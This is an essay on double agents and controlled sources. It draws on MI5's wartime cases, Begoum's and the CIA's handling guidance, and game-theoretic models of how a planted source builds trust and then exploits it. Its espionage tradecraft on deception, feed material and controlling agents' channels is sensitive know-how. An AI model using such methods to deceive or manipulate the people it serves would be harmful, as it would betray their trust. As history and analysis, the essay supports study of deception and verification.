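# Double agents and controlled sources: how counterintelligence feeds an adversary's network, and whether an AI recruiting people could detect it

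## What a double agent is and what each side wants from one

A double agent works secretly for two intelligence services and, on the orders of one, keeps important facts from the other. Armies have long used double agents, usually for a single trick, such as sending a captured spy home with a false message. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, went much further in the Second World War. In *MI5 in World War II*, the historian Christopher Andrew counts 120 German agents whom MI5 turned. The career of one of them supplies most of the subject's vocabulary.

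The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, dropped Wulf Schmidt, a Dane, into England by parachute in September 1940. MI5 was expecting him because an earlier parachutist, code-named SUMMER, had talked, partly in return for a promise that the friend due to follow him would live, according to *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that cleared the double agents' messages, and he wrote his account in 1945 as an internal report. The British arrested Schmidt quickly and took him to Camp 020, MI5's interrogation centre in west London, according to an archivist in The National Archives' *MI5*. Interrogators there threatened spies with execution, but the commandant forbade violence. *Dramatising Intelligence History on the BBC* names Schmidt as the one exception, because a visiting colonel struck him.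 Schmidt eventually broke down, and MI5 gave him the code name TATE. By mid-October he was in radio contact with Hamburg under British control, and he continued until May 1945.

Schmidt was an agent, which the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines as someone whom an intelligence service employs unofficially, often as a source of information. The officer who recruits and directs an agent is his case officer, or handler. Schmidt had one on each side, but only the British one directed him. He appeared to Hamburg to be a spy at liberty, but he was a controlled source, meaning that the opponent of the service receiving his reports decided what went into them. Wartime files call such a person a "controlled enemy agent." A service plays a radio game when it uses a captured operator's set and codes to deceive his headquarters. The true, false or mixed information it passes through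 him is feed material, and officers call the harmless but interesting part chicken feed.

Running double agents is part of counterintelligence, the work of detecting, blocking or exploiting a hostile intelligence service's operations. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, prefers a more academic definition, the study of how intelligence services are organized and behave. A double agent lets a service both exploit an adversary's operations and study that adversary at close range.

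### Who does not count as one

The most careful definition of a double agent comes from Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article for American intelligence officers that dates from the early 1960s and stayed secret until the 1990s. Begoum defines a double agent as someone who does clandestine work for two services, gives one of them information about the other (or each about the other), and withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions. The agent may also withhold it unwittingly because one service is manipulating him, but Begoum thinks this is extremely rare, since few officers could trick someone into damaging the service he believes he is helping.

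This leaves out several people whom popular accounts call double agents. The best known, Kim Philby, was a mole, or in Begoum's term a penetration. He was an officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who secretly worked for Moscow. A defector breaks with his service and goes over to the other side. Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer, tried to defect in Istanbul in 1945 by offering the British secrets in return for asylum and money, but Philby warned Moscow, and the Soviets kidnapped and executed Volkov. An informer reports on a group to a single authority. Olga Gray, a secretary whom MI5 sent into the Communist Party of Great Britain in the 1930s, deceived the party's leaders for years, but she worked only for MI5.

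The fabricator, who invents reports or peddles them on his own account, is harder to distinguish from a double agent. Begoum excludes him because he works for himself and so is nobody's agent. But Juan Pujol García, a Catalan businessman, had set out to deceive the Germans on his own initiative before he joined MI5. By Begoum's test he was a fabricator at first and became a double agent, GARBO, only when MI5 took him on. He kept inventing after that, and Andrew describes how he and his case officer persuaded the Germans that he had twenty-eight productive subagents. An invented informant of this kind is called a notional subagent.

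### How double agents begin

Begoum says that the way a case starts affects it throughout, and that almost all cases start in one of three ways.

Some agents volunteer. The trade calls them walk-ins, even if they write, telephone or send a friend instead. Eddie Chapman, an English criminal whom the Germans had trained for a year to sabotage an aircraft factory, landed in Cambridgeshire in December 1942 and, according to MI5's *Eddie Chapman*, promptly gave himself up. Others come forward before they have done any spying. In early 1940 a secretary at the German embassy in Belgrade suggested to a well-connected Yugoslav that he could do useful work for Germany in London. The man asked the British representative for advice and was told to keep talking. By December he was in England under the codename TRICYCLE, and the Abwehr was convinced that it had sent him.

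Other agents, like Schmidt, double because the enemy has caught them. Begoum expects little from this group, because a man who agrees under duress seldom changes his loyalties. Many become what officers call "piston agents", whose attitudes change each time they cross between the two sides. He makes an exception for the agent who never wanted to spy for the adversary and is relieved when someone finds him out. MI5's experience fits both the rule and the exception. TATE stayed in contact for more than four and a half years. SUMMER, who had given him away, nearly strangled a guard in January 1941 and fled on a motorcycle with a canoe, apparently hoping to paddle to the Continent. A doubled agent becomes a redoubled agent if his original service discovers what he is doing and persuades him to switch back.

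The third origin is provocation. Service A sends a man to Service B to say that he works for A and wants to change sides. He may tell the truth about himself except for the fact that A sent him. He will probably keep a second, secret channel to A, so that the one he has disclosed to B carries only what A wants B to read. He may also hide which service really controls him. In Begoum's example, an agent admits to working for an East European military service but conceals that he is controlled by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service.

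In the passive version, called the stake-out, Service A works out which of a country's citizens Service B would most like to recruit, recruits some of them first, and waits for B to approach them. Begoum thought this more promising in Africa than in Europe, where rival services had already approached most people with useful access. Officers use "dangle" for a person whom a service places in the adversary's way, or sends to volunteer, so that the adversary will recruit him.

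Accounts differ on how well dangling works. Masterman reports that MI5 almost always failed at it, even with candidates who seemed ideal, such as an Englishman with German relatives and a grudge against his own government. He calls this perhaps the most important practical lesson of the work. MI5 came closest to success with DRAGONFLY, a man born in London to German parents, whom it sent to Lisbon in November 1940, but he had already had dealings with German intelligence. Begoum says the Soviets used provocateurs extensively, especially among émigrés, though extensive use does not prove that the method worked. The two men may have been observing different targets. Masterman's explanation is specific to the Abwehr, whose officers owed their prestige to agents they had discovered themselves and so had little use for one who came to them.

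### What the controlling service gains

What a service wants from a double agent depends partly on the kind of service it is. MI5 worked in Britain, where it could call on the police, and it could wait for results. Masterman thought that MI6 would have sought quick intelligence and that the armed services would have sacrificed an agent to save a ship. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organized sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, appears mostly as a target of deception, because the Germans operated radios captured from it. X-2 was the counterespionage branch of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handles counterintelligence inside the United States and can arrest the people its double agents meet. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the American foreign intelligence service since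 1947, usually cannot make arrests where it operates.

The most immediate gain from a double agent is that he can lead to other spies. A service often gives a new agent the name of someone to turn to in trouble, and for German spies early in the war that contact was almost always a man MI5 already controlled. The Abwehr even used agents under MI5's control to equip new ones. It forged British identity cards from details supplied by one of them, code-named SNOW. A parachutist who landed in January 1941 carried papers in the name of James Rymer, a name SNOW had supplied.

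The service running a double agent also wants to learn how the adversary works, including his officers, training, codes and preferred cover stories. It infers much of this from small details. Begoum notes, for example, that an adversary who issues an agent with an automatic transmitter probably has good technical support. The adversary's questions can also indicate his plans. Masterman reasoned that the Germans would not keep asking about the defences of south-east England if they meant to land in the south-west, and that when questions about beach defences stopped altogether, the invasion was off.

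Double agents also waste the other side's resources. A headquarters that believes it has good agents in a country has less reason to send more, and Masterman put this first among the benefits, ahead of deception. The Germans also sent about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945 to maintain a network that was working against them. Begoum adds more aggressive uses, such as provoking the other service into exposing an activity it wants to hide, planting false data in its files and embarrassing it in public. When a case is about to end, the agent can use his last meeting to tell his handler how long the deception has lasted and suggest that the handler defect before his own headquarters finds out.

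Arrests are a gain, but they tend to end the usefulness of the source that made them possible. In his foreword to Masterman's book, Norman Holmes Pearson argues that it is often better to watch a known agent than to seize him, since the enemy will only send an unknown replacement.

Finally, the double agent is a channel for influence and deception. In 1943 the Germans asked an agent code-named BRONX about British preparations for gas warfare. She gave a glowing account of them and implied that gas would help Britain more than Germany. Such a message works only if the recipient already trusts the sender. A source gains credibility with reports that prove true and loses it with reports that prove false. Masterman warns that a new double agent is a liability for months or years, because his controllers are giving the enemy real information and getting no deception in return. TATE still had enough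 credibility in 1945 for the Germans to believe his report of a minefield that didn't exist.

### What the receiving service has to go on

A headquarters has little contact with a spy in enemy territory beyond his messages and perhaps an occasional meeting in a neutral city. From these it has to establish his bona fides, meaning the evidence that he is who he says he is and that nobody hostile controls him. It also has to keep testing his bona fides, access and reporting, because the enemy may catch an honest agent after he passes the first checks. This continuing work is called asset validation.

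Accurate reporting is weak evidence that a spy is genuine, because a well-run double agent also sends mostly true reports so that the occasional lie will be believed. Giving up valuable information does not prove he is genuine either. Begoum considers a walk-in who reveals something so sensitive that it seems his service would never give it away just to establish him. The man may be honest or part of a provocation, and the officer may have only the man's manner to judge by. Begoum believed that the Soviets would give up valuable information to get an important double agent accepted.

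A headquarters can agree on a security check with an operator in advance. The check is a secret, deliberate feature of his messages, such as a particular spelling mistake, and its absence warns headquarters that the enemy has captured him. Begoum confirms that a number of captured Soviet, British and German agents signalled that they were under duress. The method works only if the captors do not learn of the arrangement and someone at headquarters heeds the warning.

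The remaining option is to check the agent's reports against a source the enemy does not control. Aerial photographs, newspapers and prisoners' statements could all contradict an agent in England. So could any spies MI5 had not found, and MI5 worried a good deal about them. Comparing two agents' reports is of little use if the same enemy office has cleared both. The Abwehr also sent Karel Richter, whose mission, according to The National Archives' *Interrogation of a spy*, included finding out whether another German spy in England was really a double agent. That spy was presumably TATE, since Masterman says Richter landed in May 1941 to bring TATE money. Richter hid for two days without food, two lorry drivers noticed him when he came out onto a road, and he too ended up in MI5 custody.

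Suspicion can also lead a service to distrust genuine agents. According to Andrew, Soviet headquarters concluded in 1943 that Philby and the rest of the Cambridge Five, its best British sources, were part of a deception because their material seemed too good to be true. It did not fully accept them as genuine until a few months before D-Day.

The controlling service also has trouble telling whether the adversary has been fooled, since a headquarters that has seen through a double agent may carry on as if it had not. Begoum says it may do so to keep the man alive, to study what feed material the other side uses, to tie up the other side's officers or to distract it from something else. Continued replies are therefore poor evidence that the adversary believes the agent's reports. Unlike most services, MI5 could do better than guess, because its "secret sources" let it follow its agents' reports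 to Berlin and see how they were received.

### The evidence and its gaps

The evidence on how often either side gets what it wants includes formal models of how a source earns trust and then exploits it, manuals and in-house articles such as Begoum's, case files from the Second World War and the Cold War, and psychology experiments on telling liars from truthful people. More recent evidence comes from police and court cases involving disposable agents, whom a service recruits, usually online and for pay, for one or a few tasks with little training or vetting. The newest and most limited evidence concerns AI systems that enlist people.

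The available case files are skewed towards operations that worked and that somebody later agreed to reveal. MI5 explains in its *Centenary history policy on disclosure* that it has officially identified only a small number of agents of major historical importance, chiefly the wartime double agents. It redacts some of the files it releases, withholds some documents entirely, and did not open Camp 020's records until 1999. Failures are even harder to identify. If the enemy recognized a double agent and quietly played along, the controlling service may have recorded the case as a success, and only the enemy's own papers would correct the error. The Allies searched for the German papers as soon as the war ended, but historians have seen far less of the KGB's. Even Masterman, who had free access to MI5's files and a triumph to report, attributed much of it to extraordinary good fortune and accepted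 that nobody would ever know how many valuable cases his colleagues had turned away or dropped.

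## Formal models of how a planted source earns trust and spends it

A headquarters that checks an agent's reports against events needs some rule for how much each success should count. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds refer to the source being genuine. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine source would produce such a report, divided by the chance that a controlled one would.

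Suppose a headquarters starts with even odds that a source is genuine. It expects 80% of a genuine spy's reports to check out, since honest spies also mishear and guess, and 50% of a controlled source's. Each confirmed report then multiplies the odds that the source is genuine by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Five in a row bring the odds to about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. A report that proves false multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers the probability from 91% to 81%. At these rates, the source's controllers can restore the trust lost to one false report with about two more confirmed ones.

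The enemy, however, chooses the 50% figure. A controller who makes sure that 80% of his agent's reports are true brings the ratio to exactly 1, and checking the reports then gives no evidence of whether the agent is loyal. If headquarters doesn't realize this and keeps multiplying by 1.6 for each true report and 0.4 for each false one, after sixteen true reports and four false ones it will be 98% sure that he is loyal.

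A report that a controller would hate to send distinguishes a genuine source from a controlled one better than a routine success does. If a genuine source has a 10% chance each month of delivering something really damaging, and a controller would allow it only 1% of the time, one such report multiplies the odds that the source is genuine by ten, about as much as five routine successes. Each month without one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.99, so a year without one cuts them to about a third. But the controller chooses how often to allow such reports. Begoum thought the Soviets would accept the damage for the sake of an important agent, in which case the multiplier is much smaller than ten.

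### When an enemy tells the truth

Game theorists try to derive the controller's behaviour instead of assuming it. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. In the basic game, the informant, called the sender, knows something the receiver needs, such as which of two ports a convoy will use. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts on it, and the receiver learns the truth before the next round. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Both players know how much is at stake in each round.

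The friend tells the truth. The enemy would like to lie, but a lie exposes him, and the receiver then ignores him. So the enemy compares what a lie would gain now with what the receiver's trust would be worth later.

A two-round example shows how this works, using illustrative numbers that are not Sobel's. The receiver is 90% sure that the sender is a friend. He divides his forces between the two ports according to how far he believes the message, and his loss is the stakes times the square of his error. If he expects the truth today and the sender lies, he loses all of today's stakes. An enemy sender will lie in the last round because he no longer needs to be trusted afterward. If the receiver is still 90% sure of him then, the receiver loses 0.9², or 0.81, of tomorrow's stakes. If the receiver has caught him lying today, he will split his forces evenly tomorrow and lose only 0.25. Staying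 trusted is therefore worth 0.56 of tomorrow's stakes to the enemy, and he will certainly tell the truth today if today's stakes are smaller than that.

The planted source will certainly lie today if today's stakes exceed about 0.94 times tomorrow's. Between that threshold and a lower one of 0.56, he randomizes, lying just often enough to be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the receiver is only 60% sure of him, the lower threshold falls to 0.11 because he has much less trust to protect.

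A confirmed report should not raise trust in an agent if the stakes were so low that even an enemy would certainly have told the truth, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. Trust grows only in rounds where some enemies would have lied. The receiver should also believe the same agent more on some subjects than on others. In the example, with trust at 90%, he can rely completely on a report about something minor, because a friend and an enemy would both tell the truth. On the last and largest matter, he should put the chance that the report is true at 90%.

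The receiver also benefits from an enemy while the enemy is still building trust. The early months or years of a case, which Masterman counted as a liability, gave the Germans accurate intelligence. Sobel extends the point beyond spying, arguing that long arrangements can last without a binding contract because each party benefits from keeping his reputation until he would gain more by exploiting it.

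Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the argument to politics, with spies as their first example. They stress that every action affects beliefs as well as outcomes, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend. They also note that players often don't know how many moves remain, which a modeller can represent as a chance that the game continues. This matters because a player who knows which round is the last has more reason to lie in it. MI5 had less reason to protect TATE's credibility as the war neared its end, and his report of the imaginary minefield fits the theory, though one case hardly tests it.

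A cautious headquarters might give an agent minor tasks first and larger ones as he performs, hoping that an enemy will give himself away while the damage is slight. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a game in which one player chooses the stakes. The hidden motives belong to the person receiving information, so the closest parallel is a headquarters deciding how many names and addresses to entrust to its own agent. If the possible conflict of interest is large enough, the stakes start low and rise. The worse the conflict, the lower they start and the faster they grow, so they may stay tiny for a long time and jump near the end.

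Gradual trust of this kind doesn't screen the enemy out early. The hostile player in the model behaves well often enough to build his reputation at just the pace that keeps information flowing. Neither side wants him to reveal himself at the start, partly because the informed player benefits on average from communicating even with a biased partner. A spy service seldom benefits from communicating with an agent who is passing its secrets to the police. If it would rather have no agent than a hostile one, it should want early exposure more than the players do.

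### Waiting for the right month

In *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod grouped double agents with cracked codes, spies and new weapons as resources for surprise, which a government can usually exploit only by risking their exposure. The controller must decide whether to risk the resource today or keep it for something more important that may never come.

Deciding when to use a trusted channel for deception is a stopping problem. In a simple version, a die roll sets the stakes each month, one deception ends the channel, and an unused channel has a fixed chance of surviving to the next month. The controller should deceive when this month's roll exceeds the value of waiting, which is the survival chance times the average value of a channel still open next month.

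With 90% survival, a controller who acts on a 5 or 6 has a one-third chance of acting in any month. If W is the value of waiting, then

W = 0.9 × (5/6 + 6/6 + (4/6)W)

which gives W = 4.125. A roll of 4 is worth less than that and a 5 is worth more, so holding out for a 5 or 6 is right. With 70% survival the same reasoning gives W = 2.74, and he should act on anything from 3 up.

| Monthly survival | Acts on | Average stakes when he acts | Chance he acts before losing the channel |
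|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 only | 6.0 | 95% |
| 90% | 5 or 6 | 5.5 | 83% |
| 70% | 3 or more | 4.5 | 87% |
| 50% | 2 or more | 4.0 | 91% |

Even the best policy at 90% loses one channel in six before the controller has used it, so a service that never loses an unused double agent is probably using its agents too early.

The table is also useful to the headquarters trying to detect planted agents. Frequent checks that cut monthly survival from 90% to 70% make the controller less willing to wait for higher stakes. The average stakes of the deception then fall from 5.5 to 4.5, even when the checks never catch the agent. However, the extra meetings and couriers put honest agents at risk, which the die game leaves out.

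TATE's career gives some idea of the survival rate a good operation might achieve. At 90% a month, his chance of lasting the roughly 54 months he spent under British control would have been about 1 in 300. An even chance requires a rate of nearly 99%, and at that rate a controller should wait for a six. People remember cases like TATE because they lasted, so his career can't be used to estimate the average survival rate.

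Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. The die game produces the same effect. If the controller waits for a six, headquarters sees months of faultless reporting on ones, twos and threes, all from months when he had decided not to deceive. Axelrod also suggested that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the scope for deception. More observation can mean more confirmed detail about things the enemy was content to show.

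### Lying to someone who expects lies

In Sobel's model, the receiver listens because the sender has a track record. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Vincent Crawford (2003) asked how a lie could work without one. His example is the Allied feint at Calais before the attack on Normandy, and in his model sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

Between perfectly rational enemies, such a message should have no effect. If talk of Calais reliably drew the defenders there, the attacker would talk of Calais whenever he meant to land somewhere else, and the defenders would learn to ignore it. Crawford therefore adds players who follow simple rules. Some senders habitually tell the truth and some habitually lie, while some receivers believe what they hear and others do the reverse. A rational attacker who doesn't know which kind of defender he faces chooses his message according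 to which kind is more common. If believers outnumber contrarians, he names the place he isn't going to attack.

In some of the main cases, rational players exploit the simple players, and nobody fools the rational players. In others, the rational players randomize, which protects the simple players as well.

Crawford and Sobel give different reasons why a deception might succeed. Crawford's model requires some chance that the victim is not fully rational. In Sobel's model, a fully rational victim can know there is a 10% risk that his informant is an enemy, decide that the information is worth the risk, and still be deceived. A historian who knows only that the Germans acted on a false report can't tell which explanation applies. He would need to know what doubts they had and how valuable the report was to them, and even then the files might not show whether an officer was foolish or unlucky.

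### Agents with interests of their own

These models treat the double agent and his controller as one player. That assumption is reasonable for Schmidt, because MI5 could hold him and watch him while he transmitted. It is less suitable for agents who travel between the two services and may be loyal to neither.

In *Trusting a Double Agent*, William Grant (2021) models an agent who chooses which side to work for. The agent can gain an intelligence advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts him, so the more one service trusts him relative to its rival, the more inclined he is to work against it. Grant finds that under some conditions, one of the services does best to mix trust and distrust unpredictably. On this view, a controller should worry most about his own agent when the case is going well, a more specific warning than Begoum's remark about piston agents.

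Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, model an agent whom two rival services both coerce. He lasts only while the beliefs of both services stay inside a "corridor of survival", the range in which each would rather continue the relationship than end it. They show that such an arrangement can exist but must eventually collapse, because the services keep learning about him, the risks of exposure compound, and the approach of a known end removes the reasons for restraint. His own work speeds up the collapse, because one of the services can infer what type of agent he is from his effort and how traceable it is. Adding more rival agencies shortens his expected career exponentially.

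The inevitability comes partly from the model's assumptions that the game has a fixed number of rounds and that two masters threaten the agent. TATE's case ended because the war ended. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia say their predictions are consistent with historical patterns from Philby to the Cold War mole hunts, but Philby was a willing mole, whereas both sides coerce the agent in their model. It would be better to test the model's predictions about how an agent's lifespan relates to monitoring, punishment and the cost of protecting him, if anybody could assemble the cases.

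*Spies in a barrel* (2025), a model of counterintelligence policy in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, includes a similar kind of learning. The state infers what foreign agents are doing from their earlier choices. The agents can hold back to limit what the state learns, so an agent may be quiet out of caution.

### Where the assumptions fail

In Sobel's model, both players know what each round is worth. In practice, the controller usually knows this much better than the receiver. A question about a harbour may be routine to the officer who sends it and critical to the people who know that a convoy will sail from there on Thursday. If the receiver can't recognize a high-stakes round, he can't apply the extra doubt that the theory recommends.

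The receiver is also several people. A case officer recruits the agent, analysts assess the reports and a commander acts on them. If the case officer's prestige depends on his agent, as it did in the Abwehr, he may forward the successes and explain away the failures. The commander will then see a good record whether or not the agent is genuine, so he should learn nothing from it. The case officer has the whole record and could still use Bayes' rule to assess the agent, but he has the least desire to do so.

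The five confirmed reports in the opening example raised the odds that the source was genuine to 10.5 to 1 only because each counted as independent evidence. A controlled source's reports are not independent, because they follow a single plan. Suppose half of all controllers begin with a long run of true reports and the other half lie from the first day. A controlled source's reports are still true 50% of the time on average, but the chance that his first five are all true is now 50%, against 33% for a genuine spy who makes honest mistakes. Five true reports therefore lower the probability that a source is genuine from 50% to 40%. Moscow reasoned roughly this way when it mistakenly doubted the Cambridge Five.

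Sobel's remaining assumptions, both unrealistic, are that the receiver cannot check a report before he acts and always learns afterwards whether it was true. If a photograph can settle the matter in advance, a lie is useless. If the truth comes out only half the time, an enemy risks less by lying. In the two-round example, he is then certain to be truthful only when today's stakes are below 0.28 of tomorrow's, rather than 0.56. Vague or unverifiable reports therefore appeal to a controller, who can mislead with them and keep most of his credibility.

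The theory also assumes that the controller knows how much the receiver trusts him, which few services besides MI5 have been able to find out. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) examine how reputation affects the exploitation of a secret source over time, including the case for not acting on intelligence in order to appear ignorant. A headquarters that knowingly plays along with a double agent is likewise pretending to be fooled, and the controller may keep relying on trust that no longer exists.

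The models show why a source under hostile control might report truthfully, why trust should vary with the stakes, and why a controller's patience depends on how safe he thinks his channel is. They don't supply the numbers, and the known cases are too skewed a sample to show how often controlled sources tell the truth. The starting odds that a source is genuine are just as hard to obtain and matter as much. If one source in ten is genuine, rather than one in two, the same five confirmed reports give a 54% chance that the source is genuine, instead of 91%.

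## What the services' manuals say about choosing and controlling a double agent

Officers who run double agents have to judge them without reliable odds, so they rely on rules that colleagues have drawn from earlier cases. Two American texts, Begoum's article and the CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960), set out such rules in detail. The guide was a secret handbook for officers abroad and refers to the agency by its code name, KUBARK. It combines the findings of a two-year analysis of the agency's double-agent cases by the CIA's counterintelligence staff with the views of senior officers. It became public with the government's records on the assassination of President Kennedy. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, the CIA's 1963 interrogation manual referred interrogators to the guide for questioning suspected double agents.

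Begoum's article repeats the guide's definition of a double agent, its four tests and much of its psychological profile, in places almost word for word. Paperless Archives' *CIA Field Double Agent Manual*, a document seller's catalogue entry, dates the article to 1962, two years after the guide, and describes the author as an unidentified writer using the name Begoum. Both texts probably rest on the same files, so they should count as one source.

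### Four questions about a candidate

Before taking on a double agent, a case officer is supposed to ask whether the agent has told the service everything, whether he can last in the role, whether the adversary trusts him, and whether the service can control his communications with both sides.

Begoum thought one or two meetings would usually produce enough detail to check a man's story against files, outside leads and a polygraph. The officer has to work fast because he can't undo a recruitment. He worries most that the man has left out earlier work for an intelligence service or a second secret channel to the adversary.

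The CIA suggested some quick checks. The officer should trace any friends or relatives the man has nearby, since a provocateur may have orders to contact a friend or relative who already works for his service. The officer should also have the man's documents examined and listen for professional jargon if the man claims to have no training. He should ask about arrests, because a quick release in a communist country may mean that the police recruited the man. He could also ask the man to sign a statement that, if the adversary ever held him and used him for propaganda, this would be evidence of coercion. A man who refused might be under hostile control, or might only be timid.

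If the man said that his headquarters sent him messages by radio, the CIA could listen for the next one, which would normally come within a week. This check doesn't depend on his word, but because a provocateur would receive messages too, it confirms only that the man works for the adversary.

Begoum calls a double agent's ability to last "stayability", which covers both his continuing access to the adversary service and his stamina under the strain of a double life. The officer has to predict both, mostly from conversation, and Begoum admits that officers can seldom call on a psychiatrist. A candidate who seems unlikely to last may still suit a short operation.

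The adversary's trust is easier to assess because an adversary spends money and effort on agents it trusts. The officer can look at the man's pay, training and length of service, the quality of his communications equipment, the seniority of the adversary's case officer and the importance of his assignments. If the adversary doesn't trust him much, doubling him will yield little. But an adversary would equip a trusted agent well whether or not it had sent him to be doubled. Its trust therefore helps to predict how much a case could produce, but is weak evidence of whose side the man is on.

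Communications are the hardest to deal with. An officer would have to be present whenever the agent sent or received messages to control a radio link directly. The CIA thought this rarely practical and recommended monitoring all the traffic instead, which it could do without telling the agent. Couriers and hiding places for messages also need surveillance, which Begoum warns takes a great deal of time, skill and manpower.

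Begoum would accept a candidate who failed one or even two of the tests if the case had unusual advantages. The CIA wanted its officers to ask the same questions again as the operation went on. Neither text explains how to weigh one answer against another.

### Control as leverage

Begoum defines control as a case officer's ability to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour by using physical or psychological leverage, or showing that he could use it. The CIA used nearly the same definition in its 1963 interrogation manual. Begoum thought officers talked a good deal of nonsense about control because they treated it as something they either had or lacked.

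MI5 had almost complete physical control of TATE, but a service seldom has that in peacetime. It may be able to watch an agent's home, or it may control the building where he works while he lives beyond its reach. An agent who travels in and out of the adversary's territory is even harder to control. An American officer abroad has no power of arrest. Too much pressure can also backfire, because the agent can always escape it by confessing to the other side.

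Money is a gentler means of control. Begoum wanted agents to hand over everything they received from the adversary, since a man who keeps some of it may grow confused about whom he works for. The officer could put the payments in a bank account in a third country instead of confiscating them, and promise the agent the lump sum when the operation ended successfully, which would give him a reason to see it through.

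Control of communications matters most because almost anything an agent does for the adversary ends in a message. A service that knows every channel he uses, and can read and stop all his messages, has considerable control over him even if it can't lock him up. If he has kept a channel secret, the letters the CIA approves will look loyal, and the officer who checks them will grow more confident for no good reason. The CIA recognized that even an agent it had apparently caught might be part of an adversary's plan. The adversary could let the CIA discover some of his story, then learn through the hidden channel how much he had admitted.

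An agent can signal duress within a message that his captor has approved, for example by leaving out a security check, so he needs no second channel. Begoum warns that a well-trained agent can do this even when the service controls his communications completely.

When a double agent meets the adversary in person, the controlling service depends largely on his account of the meeting. The CIA also relied mainly on meetings for its own contact with agents. These meetings exposed its officers to an agent who might be favouring the other side, but they let an officer question him, study him and use a polygraph. If the CIA dealt with him only by letter or radio, it could test little except his reports. The CIA blacked out the pages on its own control of agents before releasing the guide, so Begoum is the fuller source on leverage.

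### Running the case without showing it

Many of the handling rules are meant to keep the adversary from noticing a change in the agent after he has been turned. Begoum advises against teaching him anything he needs for his spying for the adversary. An officer may train him to report on the adversary's service and to meet his new handlers safely, but if his work for the adversary suddenly improves, the adversary's case officer may wonder who taught him.

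For the same reason, it is also better to let him find his own information. The CIA knew that adversary services asked agents how and from whom they had obtained each important item, and sometimes tested them with questions whose answers the service already knew. An agent with real access can answer naturally, but one whose controllers supply his reports has to remember a story for each. The controllers also have to get the material cleared.

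Officers found it harder to obey the rule against solving the adversary's problems. The CIA had seen hostile services meet agents in their homes, reveal their work to their families and send them on trips with no cover story. An American officer who feared that the local police would notice might want to improve the agent's security. The CIA told him not to, because his help was more likely to expose the operation than to save it. At most, a fairly sophisticated agent could complain to the adversary's handler about the poor security. If the adversary ordered a journey the agent couldn't afford, the CIA officer should hesitate to pay, because the order might be a test. Begoum applied the rule even to an agent facing arrest. The agent should take his problem to the adversary, who might have to reveal another agent or contact in order to help him. The officer should explain that he is staying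 out of it for the agent's safety, which is true but may not reassure him.

Begoum also tells officers to keep their knowledge to themselves and run each double agent using the information that agent has supplied. He thinks junior officers are tempted to impress an agent by seeming to know everything. The CIA wanted its officers to act, as far as possible, as if the agent would repeat whatever he learned to the adversary. Some had dismissed the danger, reasoning that the agent knew only a face and a cover name. Begoum adds that discretion reassures an experienced agent, who can infer that the officer will be equally careful with the agent's secrets.

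An officer should never stop testing an agent, and the tests shouldn't depend on the agent. The CIA called it plainly insecure to run a case as a series of interviews in which an officer wrote down unchecked claims. Checking the substance of reports can also mislead an officer who is wrong about which service might control the agent. Suppose a Polish agent gives the CIA information so damaging to Polish intelligence that the Poles would surely never have released it. This seems to prove his loyalty, unless he is secretly working for the KGB, which may be willing to sacrifice Polish secrets. If he is, an officer who considered only Polish control in the Bayesian calculation would greatly overestimate how much the report should raise his trust in the agent.

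To avoid such mistakes, both texts recommend "mirror-reading", which means looking at each development as the adversary would. Begoum insists that the officer imagine being the adversary, with the adversary's habits and motives, rather than an American in the adversary's position.

The officer should also decide early how the case will end. If he drops it, he leaves a hostile agent unsupervised. If he plans to hand the agent to a friendly local service, he should do so while the case still has some value, because that service is then more likely to accept and the agent will have learned less about the CIA. The CIA normally ruled out prosecution, partly because it had condoned the agent's spying. An officer who wanted to keep that option had to preserve evidence from the start.

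### The agent as a con man

The CIA counted seven willing double agents for each unwilling one and described two very different personalities. The willing agent was clever, talkative, vain and calm in danger. He handled boredom badly and in quiet periods might turn to drink, affairs or shady deals. He distrusted other people, formed few lasting attachments and wanted quick rewards. No willing agent in the cases refused payment, and nearly all pressed for more. Both texts compare this type to a con man or, in the psychiatric language of the time, a sociopath.

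The unwilling agent was anxious, loyal to his family and more dependable from day to day. He was less dependable over a longer period, because he wanted the operation to finish and might make a careless mistake that would end it.

An officer should therefore give a willing agent short-term goals, avoid competing with him and never count on his friendship. The officer shouldn't assume that a wife in communist territory gives anyone much hold over the agent. An unwilling agent needs detailed briefings, reassurance and, above all, an agreed finishing date.

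The evidence for the two portraits is thin. In most cases, the officers wrote little or nothing about their agents' personalities. The guide gives percentages for the agents' motives, as reported by the agents and their case officers, but not the total number of cases.

| Reported motive | For serving the CIA | For serving the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 77% | 50% |
| Politics | 55% | none |
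| Pleasure in secrecy | 50% | 27% |
| Personal reasons | 50% | 14% |
| Self-protection | 41% | 27% |
| Ideology | 23% | none |
| Fear | 23% | 50% |
| Patriotism | 9% | none |

These percentages could come from a sample as small as 22, although 44 or 56 would also fit. With 22 cases and a ratio of seven to one, the description of unwilling agents would be based on about three people.

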